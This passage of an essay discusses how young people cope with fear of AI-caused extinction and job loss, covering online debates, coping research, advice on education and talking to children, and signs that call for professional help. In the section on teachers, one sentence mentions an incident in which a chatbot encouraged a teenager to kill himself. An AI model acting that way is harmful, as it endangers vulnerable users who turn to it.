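Other commenters went further and said that alignment work itself does harm. One argued that if researchers make AI a little safer, the owners of the company will go faster and take as much risk as before, while outsiders face more disruption. Responding to a satirical version of this charge, Barak said that alignment researchers are trying to steer the ship, and that readers were still free to campaign for regulation or a pause.

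### The comparison with dying patients

One reader thought people should seek the kind of calm that someone with terminal cancer can have, rather than try to convince themselves that nothing bad will happen. A commenter who used to work with hospice patients had found that those most at peace were typically those who had most fully accepted that they were dying. This commenter thought Parv's essay read like healthy grief, and that answering it with "the experts got this" was disingenuous and likely to lead to denial.

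Barak had written that readers should disagree with his predictions and that distrusting middle-aged professors had never been more sensible, so he had not asked anyone to trust the experts. His main reply was that the probability of doom is far too low to justify the comparison.

That seems right for most estimates of the risk. A hospice patient who accepts death gives up little because the prognosis is nearly certain, but a student who accepts death at 25 and drops out of college will have made a serious mistake if the world is still there at 40. The former hospice worker also said that doctors should tell patients the good and the bad about every option before they choose, which applies even when the prognosis is uncertain. A patient with a serious illness and uncertain odds might be a better comparison. A good doctor would give that patient the odds if asked, without telling them to prepare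 for death or promising a recovery.

Barak thought nuclear war was a closer comparison, though an imperfect one because people already feel the effects of AI. His Cold War example shows that people can live normally under such a threat, even without expecting it to end well. Most of the high school seniors who expected annihilation in the early 1980s presumably kept up with their schoolwork, but the fear may still have harmed them.

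Another commenter objected that people could have prepared for nuclear war and that simple precautions would have saved many lives. The commenter thought the attitude that "either it doesn't happen or we all die" had led society to spend far too little on recovery. Barak said he was not defending that attitude as policy. He said ordinary people probably should have done more for disarmament, but he didn't think they should have lived in constant fear.

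### Not knowing how to plan

Barak was least prepared for readers whose main worry was how to live if doom doesn't come. One said that students often asked for advice on college and careers, and that the only honest answer was "I don't know", along with a warning against entry-level software jobs. The same reader argued that telling students to be smart and caring would not keep them from becoming homeless.

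A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, developed the point. "The uncertainty is not a comfort", the commenter told Barak. "It's the heart of the problem." The commenter argued that people born into a bad economy can at least see what they face, lower their ambitions and plan modestly. Young people now hear from equally distinguished experts that AI will automate very little and that it will automate nearly everything. They do not have the means to bet on every outcome, and they have no obvious expert to follow.

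Barak first answered as though the subject were still extinction. He expected AI to turn out well for nearly everyone or badly for nearly everyone. That is plausible for extinction, but less so for careers. Barak had said that some companies seemed to be hiring fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI, and that people with ten to fifteen years of experience might end up worse off. If so, how people fare would depend heavily on which job they have and when they started.

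Once the MIRI employee explained that extinction was not the subject, Barak acknowledged that he had addressed only part of what people fear, "and maybe not the most important part". He had left jobs out because he thought LessWrong readers mostly worried about other things. The surveys show that young people in general do worry about jobs.

Their argument then turned to economics. Barak said new technologies had done more good than harm overall. Another commenter replied that this was true only in the long run, and that by some accounts wages had taken up to a century to recover from earlier disruptions. Barak hoped voters today have more influence than English factory workers did in the 1700s. He thought the United States could afford Scandinavian levels of social support if AI pushed growth per person well above its usual 2% or so, but he was not sure its politics would lead to that. The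 MIRI employee was more pessimistic about governments and companies, and the exchange ended there.

This is a gap in the 1−X argument. Setting doom aside leaves all the other possible futures, and they call for different plans. A student who follows Barak's advice still does not know whether to study software, nursing or law.

### Where they agreed

Parv joined the discussion to say he had not meant to sound resigned. He intended "to win in worlds where winning is possible", while recognizing that things would probably not be OK. He agreed that living in a constant state of emergency is very bad for people, but he thought someone could take in the risk deeply, including emotionally, and still be productive and happy.

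Barak replied, "I think we are in agreement!" He wrote that whatever people expect, they should do what good they can where they have influence, and stay sane without obsessing over the rest. He admitted this was easier for him because he thinks things will probably turn out well.

Parv and Barak still disagreed about the forecast. They may also have disagreed about how much of the danger a person ought to feel, since Parv valued his grief and Barak mostly wanted young people to spend their time on other things. But neither had to change his p(doom) to agree that young people should take the risk seriously without living in alarm.

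### "AI is a Meteor"

At New Year Barak had called the coming decades "a marathon, not a sprint", but his message to Harvard's graduating class, published in the student newspaper in May 2026, was more urgent. In *AI is a Meteor. Don’t be a Dinosaur* (2026), he told students of every subject to master AI and use it as much as they could, including the coding agents that many of them had never tried. He expected small teams of young people to achieve what used to take companies with thousands of employees. He also urged them to keep a critical eye on AI companies and governments, especially on the concentration of power.

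He had a difficult audience. That same week, graduates cheered when the comedian Ronny Chieng called for destroying AI, according to Harvard Magazine's *Ronny Chieng Tells Harvard to ‘Destroy AI’ as Graduates Cheer* (2026).

One reader of Barak's blog said the title sounded like a man announcing that the thing he was happily building would kill most of them. Barak replied that it was a metaphor and that the article was clearly about economic adaptation rather than physical survival.

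A computer science teacher who signed as Huck, and who had long admired Barak's work, called the essay "tone-deaf and perhaps even dangerous". Huck wrote that for most people, earning a living *is* physical survival. Some of Huck's best students were struggling to find jobs, while the average OpenAI employee reportedly received $1.5 million in total compensation. Huck considered telling those students to use more AI as condescending as telling tradespeople to "learn to code" ten years earlier, and thought real expertise in computer science would serve them better.

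Barak answered that he was optimistic about young people because times of transition favor them. He had written the essay after a Harvard senior told him that none of his friends outside computer science used anything more advanced than basic chat. That is a fair reason to tell students about better tools, but it doesn't answer Huck's point about students who have the skills and still can't find work.

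Barak also posted *AI is a Meteor. Don’t be a Dinosaur* on LessWrong, where a reader joked that a dinosaur could have chosen a career that was safe from meteors. Barak noted that this reader's profile gave a p(doom) of 92%, and suggested thinking of the essay as advice for the other 8%. The reader replied that about five of those eight percentage points were futures in which governments soon ban large training runs. Barak took this to mean that the essay was relevant only in the other three. The reader corrected him, saying that in most of the five, people might go on using already widespread AI models, so advice about AI could still help. But for someone with these beliefs, most of that 8% depends on governments passing such a ban, so campaigning for one would be at least as sensible as learning to use AI.

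## Advice for frightened young people and for those who talk to them

No health body seems to have published guidance on fear of extinction from AI, although Coleman (2026) reports in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that more people are bringing worries about AI to therapy. Most of the advice comes from people who were frightened themselves and wrote down what helped. Clinical practice with other anxieties supports some of it, and so does research on young people and climate change. But nobody seems to have tested any of it on teenagers who fear AI doom.

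### Frightened teenagers and students

In 2023 a content writer asked for help on the EA Forum. She had first worried that a chatbot would take her job, and reading about that led her to Hinton and then Yudkowsky. She spent every free moment looking up timelines and p(doom) estimates, which felt like getting diagnoses from thirty different doctors. She found it hard to save money or look for a job she liked. One person encouraged her to keep writing about what she learned. Others argued about whether supervolcanoes are a comparable danger, which probably did not calm her.

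A LessWrong user who had nightmares about dying within five years got more practical answers. One person asked whether the user had read the counterarguments, since anyone who hears mostly one side will find it convincing. This is sensible advice, but the content writer had already spent a month looking for moderate experts and had only become more confused. Academy of CBT's *Assessing AI Use in CBT*, by a therapist who treats anxiety, lists late-night forum scrolling among the ways that people seek reassurance and keep their anxiety going. Each check brings a little relief, the doubt returns, and the person checks again. It therefore makes sense to read the best case on each side once, but not to look for new estimates every night.

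*A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* appeared on LessWrong in April 2022, after Yudkowsky had published an extremely pessimistic post. It advises readers to form their own view, be gentle with themselves and avoid rash action. One reader replied that forming a view was the hard part, because after years of reading they still couldn't judge which experts to trust. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky is a pessimistic outlier even among AI safety specialists, and saw little reason to defer to him over the others. A teenager can use that answer without understanding the technical arguments.

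Three years later the same author, by then a parent who thought doom very likely, published *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*. Its main advice is to allow painful feelings instead of fighting them, and then get on with whatever is worth doing. The author describes this as a personal version of acceptance and commitment therapy and similar methods. In that therapy, patients learn to tolerate difficult thoughts while acting on their own values. A person can accept their fear of doom without accepting doom itself, and can still campaign to prevent it.

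A longtime PauseAI volunteer recommends taking action to relieve anxiety. The volunteer had been terrified of talking to strangers but started a local group alone, and after one meeting a state legislator drafted an AI safety bill. The volunteer still feels anxious when taking action and depressed when not, but the anxiety is now about things like giving presentations. A 21-year-old who replied to Parv had recovered from depression through meditation and coaching, and thought the situation didn't have to cause psychological pain. Parv thought some pain was reasonable, and worried that deep calm could turn into an unfounded belief that everything will be fine.

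They disagree most about how much to think about doom. The *Slow Guide* tells readers not to look away. A commenter with a background in psychiatry told the user with nightmares to try not to think about it, do something productive or enjoyable, and keep medical help in mind. The *Slow Guide*'s author expects to look at doom too much and suffer a bit for it, but thinks this may be good for a world that looks too little. An adult can choose to make that sacrifice, but it would be bad to advise a 14-year-old to do the same.

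### Research on threats that one person cannot remove

All of those people were describing what had worked for themselves or for people they knew. Maria Ojala, a Swedish researcher, has studied larger groups of young people coping with climate change, which no individual can stop either. *Eco-anxiety in children*, a review of research, describes the three kinds of coping that she distinguishes:

- Problem-focused coping means looking for information and doing something about the threat.
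- Emotion-focused coping means trying to get rid of the bad feeling, for example by playing down the threat, finding a distraction or turning to other people for support.
- Meaning-focused coping means admitting that the problem is real while finding grounds for hope, such as trust in the people who are working on it.

Another review, *Positive Youth Development in the Context of Climate Change*, summarizes two of Ojala's studies. One covered 348 Swedes in three groups, with average ages of about 12, 16 and 23. In every group, hope came mainly from meaning-focused coping. They controlled their worry mostly by distancing themselves from the problem, which was more common among the children, or by trying to do something about it.

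The other study covered 321 teenagers, averaging 17 years old. Those who used problem-focused or meaning-focused coping did more for the environment and were more confident that their actions would help. But Ojala found that only meaning-focused coping went with greater well-being. Problem-focused teenagers tended to feel worse in daily life, apparently because they worried more. This fits the PauseAI volunteer's experience quite well. Action may help the cause and some people's mood, but a frightened teenager probably also needs a reason for hope.

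Ojala also distinguishes "constructive hope" from hope that depends on denying how serious the problem is. According to *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair*, young people with constructive hope believe that collective action can reduce the danger, and they tend to do more about it. Those whose hope depends on denial tend to do less. Their hope is also fragile, like the comfort LeCun offered by pointing to AI's weak reasoning.

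These studies show correlation, not causation, and a cheerful teenager may simply find hope easier. The findings may also not fully apply to AI, since a teenager can cycle to school but can't do anything similar about superintelligence. Meaning-focused coping probably transfers best because it requires no influence over the outcome.

### Whether to stay in education

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, recommends plans that make sense whether or not doom comes. He thinks doom is very likely, but his central claim is that "Normal Life is Worth Living". He argues that a normal future could still happen, and that people who haven't prepared for one will feel the strain long before it arrives. He recalls that employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned for nuclear war, didn't save for retirement because they didn't expect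 to live that long. His advice rests on personal judgment and on watching people he knows make similar mistakes.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a student is deciding whether to start a four-year degree. It would cost her $160,000 in fees and lost wages, then raise her pay by $20,000 a year for forty years. The extra pay would stop early if superintelligence killed everyone or made the degree useless.

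| When the degree stops being useful | Gain or loss from taking it |
|---|---|
| At graduation | −$160,000 |
| 10 years from now | −$40,000 |
| 12 years from now | $0 |
| 24 years from now, in 2050 | +$240,000 |
| Not during her career | +$640,000 |

If a prospective student were certain that artificial general intelligence would arrive in less than twelve years, the degree would not pay off. If she accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050, it pays off well. But nobody knows the date. If she thinks the degree will become useless either at graduation or never, it is worth taking unless she puts the chance that it becomes useless above 80%. A student who is halfway through has already paid half the cost, so her threshold is 90%.

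Her p(doom) hardly matters here, because someone who expects a wonderful superintelligence in four years has as much reason to skip the degree as someone who expects a deadly one. Ordinary automation matters more. If AI only halves the extra pay to $10,000 a year, the threshold for a new student falls from 80% to 60%. So her choice of degree and its price may deserve more thought than whether the world will end. In 2023 Mowshowitz suggested learning to code, which now looks like worse advice for anyone who wants an entry-level software job.

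The decision is easier for a high school student. A 15-year-old can earn very little by leaving school, and would lose friends and most later options. Even the student who told Parv that superintelligence would probably exist before graduation has good reason to stay. A college student who is desperate to do something else can often take a year's leave, which would set them back much less than dropping out if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

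Borrowing heavily to study AI safety is riskier. The reader who couldn't judge the experts had the impression that people on LessWrong wanted others to quit their jobs and take out loans for an advanced degree in machine learning. Several people replied that grants could cover the training and that much useful work doesn't require such a degree. Mowshowitz advises against large debts other than a mortgage, and asks what borrowers will do if the world has not ended by 2033 and the loans are due.

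### Parents

Mowshowitz also discusses whether parents should tell their children that they may not grow up. He would not hide the risk from his own children, any more than he would hide the risk of nuclear war. But he thinks raising it as a warning would distress them "to no purpose".

A reader asked how and when to tell children about AI doom, and a mother replied that hers had not asked about AI. One daughter had learned at about four how the dinosaurs died, and would look out of the window for asteroids without seeming upset. The mother thought that young children mostly mind dying themselves and being separated from people they love, and that everyone else dying too adds little to their distress. Learning about death had led to some tears at bedtime but few other obvious effects.

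The mother was probably Julia Wise, because her *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024) tells the same story about asteroids. She writes that she and her husband say "not a lot" to their children about AI. The children seem more worried about climate change and pandas, which they hear about outside the family. They go to school as usual, partly because, judging by the pandemic, they would not be happier at home. But Wise tries to live as though life might be short, with more hugs and travel.

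The mother who replied to Mowshowitz also described a less successful conversation. An eight-year-old asked whether humans would go extinct in the child's lifetime. The mother's husband said definitely not, because humans can't be extinct while you are alive, but this didn't comfort the child.

This is one family's experience with fairly young children. Mowshowitz was also writing in March 2023, when a child was much less likely to hear about extinction from anyone else. The warnings have since reached many more people. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who stopped on the walk home from her children's elementary school after reading on social media that AI could cause human extinction. Many teenagers use the same sites, and a parent's silence doesn't help a teenager who has already seen the warnings.

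Some experimental evidence weighs against silence. In *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* (2025), a randomized trial, short videos with a positive message about climate change made teenagers more hopeful. Those who watched something unrelated were notably less hopeful, and the researchers suggest that even pessimistic discussion may be better than none. The researchers had not expected this result, and the teenagers presumably knew about climate change already, so it is not a reason to tell a six-year-old about AI doom.

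When news is frightening, the American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents to ask first what the child has already heard, then give basic facts without graphic detail and limit repeated exposure to the coverage. A parent can ask a 13-year-old what people at school say about AI without announcing that anyone may die. It is probably better to wait for a four-year-old to ask.

Much of the recent advice to parents about AI covers subjects other than doom. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk to your kids* (2026) suggests asking how AI products work, why companies designed them that way and how they make children feel. Pitt Cyber, a center at the University of Pittsburgh, offers a conversation guide on topics like errors, personal data and attention. *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI* (Bernard and McNall, 2026) aims to make children feel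 at ease with the technology, but it opens with Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. Parents who start with that warning should be prepared to answer children's questions about it.

### Teachers, film-makers and public speakers

In *How to discuss AI Risks*, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 statement on extinction, recommends starting from shared values, using plain words, avoiding hyperbole, speaking personally, listening first and offering some hope. The tips draw on campaigning experience and do not mention minors.

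Plain words and listening work at any age, but some of the other advice needs changing for a classroom. The center suggests mentioning real incidents, including one in which a chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill himself, which a speaker should not bring up casually with 13-year-olds. The center also treats worry about unemployment as a way to start talking about humans losing control. That may work with a voter, but it could turn an anxious student's fear about jobs into a fear of extinction, as happened to the content writer. The center also suggests voting on the issue, which minors can't do.

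Teachers may also want to show *The AI Doc*, as fitzyhistory argues in *The AI:Doc Should Be Required Viewing in Schools*. Common Sense Media's family review, *The AI Doc*, recommends the film for ages 13 and up and suggests asking whether it left children more curious, more worried or both. That is a good first question because it lets a frightened student speak before the class starts debating policy. The review also directs families to the film's official educator's guide. The Center for Humane Technology has a separate discussion guide for friends and family, and promotes it in *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday*, which also invites readers to join the center's campaign. Teachers who use campaign material should tell students that it comes from a campaign.

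How a lesson ends may matter as much as its content. Smith's *Discussion Guide*, written for a different documentary, advises choosing one or two prompts and leaving time to plan next steps, so that people can leave a difficult conversation with some energy. This advice comes from experience running discussions, but the climate trial also suggests that a hopeful message helps. The hope has to be honest, however, and *From eco-anxiety to eco-hope* calls for a balance between fatalism and too much emphasis on optimism. The film's line about children not reaching high school lacks that balance when a speaker repeats it on its own.

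### When to get professional help

A bad week after a frightening film is normal, and fear of AI doom is not an illness. A young person should see a doctor or therapist if the fear lasts for weeks and disrupts sleep, eating, schoolwork or friendships, or if they can't stop checking for news. Another warning sign is giving up activities they used to enjoy because nothing seems worth doing. Anyone who talks about suicide or self-harm needs help the same day. In the United States, anyone can call or text 988.

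These are common signs of anxiety and depression, and the standard treatments are a reasonable place to start. Cognitive behavioral therapy helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behavior, and GlobalRPH (2026) describes it as one of the most extensively studied treatments for children. The *Slow Guide* recommends a form of it called exposure and response prevention, in which a person faces the frightening thought without doing the checking that usually follows.

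Clinicians have little guidance specific to AI. Edgington and Nelson (2026), in *AI and Existential Dread*, argue that intake forms may miss a teenager's fears about AI, and that clinicians should ask open questions when a patient seems unmotivated or says everything is futile. They suggest acceptance and commitment therapy and narrative therapy, which helps people retell the story of who they are. But their paper is a three-page commentary without patient data, and it is mostly about teenagers who feel that AI has made them replaceable. They also recommend explaining AI's limitations, which would do little to help a teenager who fears what AI will be able to do later.

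### An answer for a 13-year-old

Suppose a 13-year-old asks, "Are we all going to die?" A parent who shares the median view of surveyed researchers could answer with the words in the left column, pausing after the first line to listen.

| What the parent says | The advice it follows | What that advice rests on |
|---|---|---|
| "What have you heard?" | Ask before explaining, as pediatricians and the Center for AI Safety recommend | Clinical practice and campaigning experience |
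| "Nobody knows for sure, but I don't think AI is going to kill us." | Answer honestly without promising | Clinical practice, and surveys of researchers for the forecast |
| "Some experts are very worried about it, but most of them think it probably won't happen." | Do not hide the risk or dwell on it, as Mowshowitz advises | Personal judgment |
| "Lots of people are working on making AI safer, and that's a job for adults, not for you." | Give real grounds for hope, as in Ojala's meaning-focused coping | Research on climate worry |
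| "It's OK to feel scared. You don't have to make the feeling go away." | Make room for the feeling, as in the *Slow Guide* | Personal experience and a form of therapy |
| "If you'd like to do something about it, I'll help you." | Offer action without demanding it | Research on climate worry and personal experience |
| "We're still going swimming on Saturday." | Keep normal life going, as Wise does | Personal experience |
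| "If you can't sleep or can't stop thinking about it, tell me, and we'll find someone who can help." | Watch for signs that the fear is taking over | Clinical practice |

A parent who thinks doom is likely can't honestly use the second line. They could say "I'm more worried than most people, but nobody knows" instead, and keep the rest of the answer. If the child asks the same thing every night, looking up fresh evidence each time would feed the cycle of checking and relief. It is better to remind the child of the first answer, ask what made the worry come back today, and then carry on with the evening.
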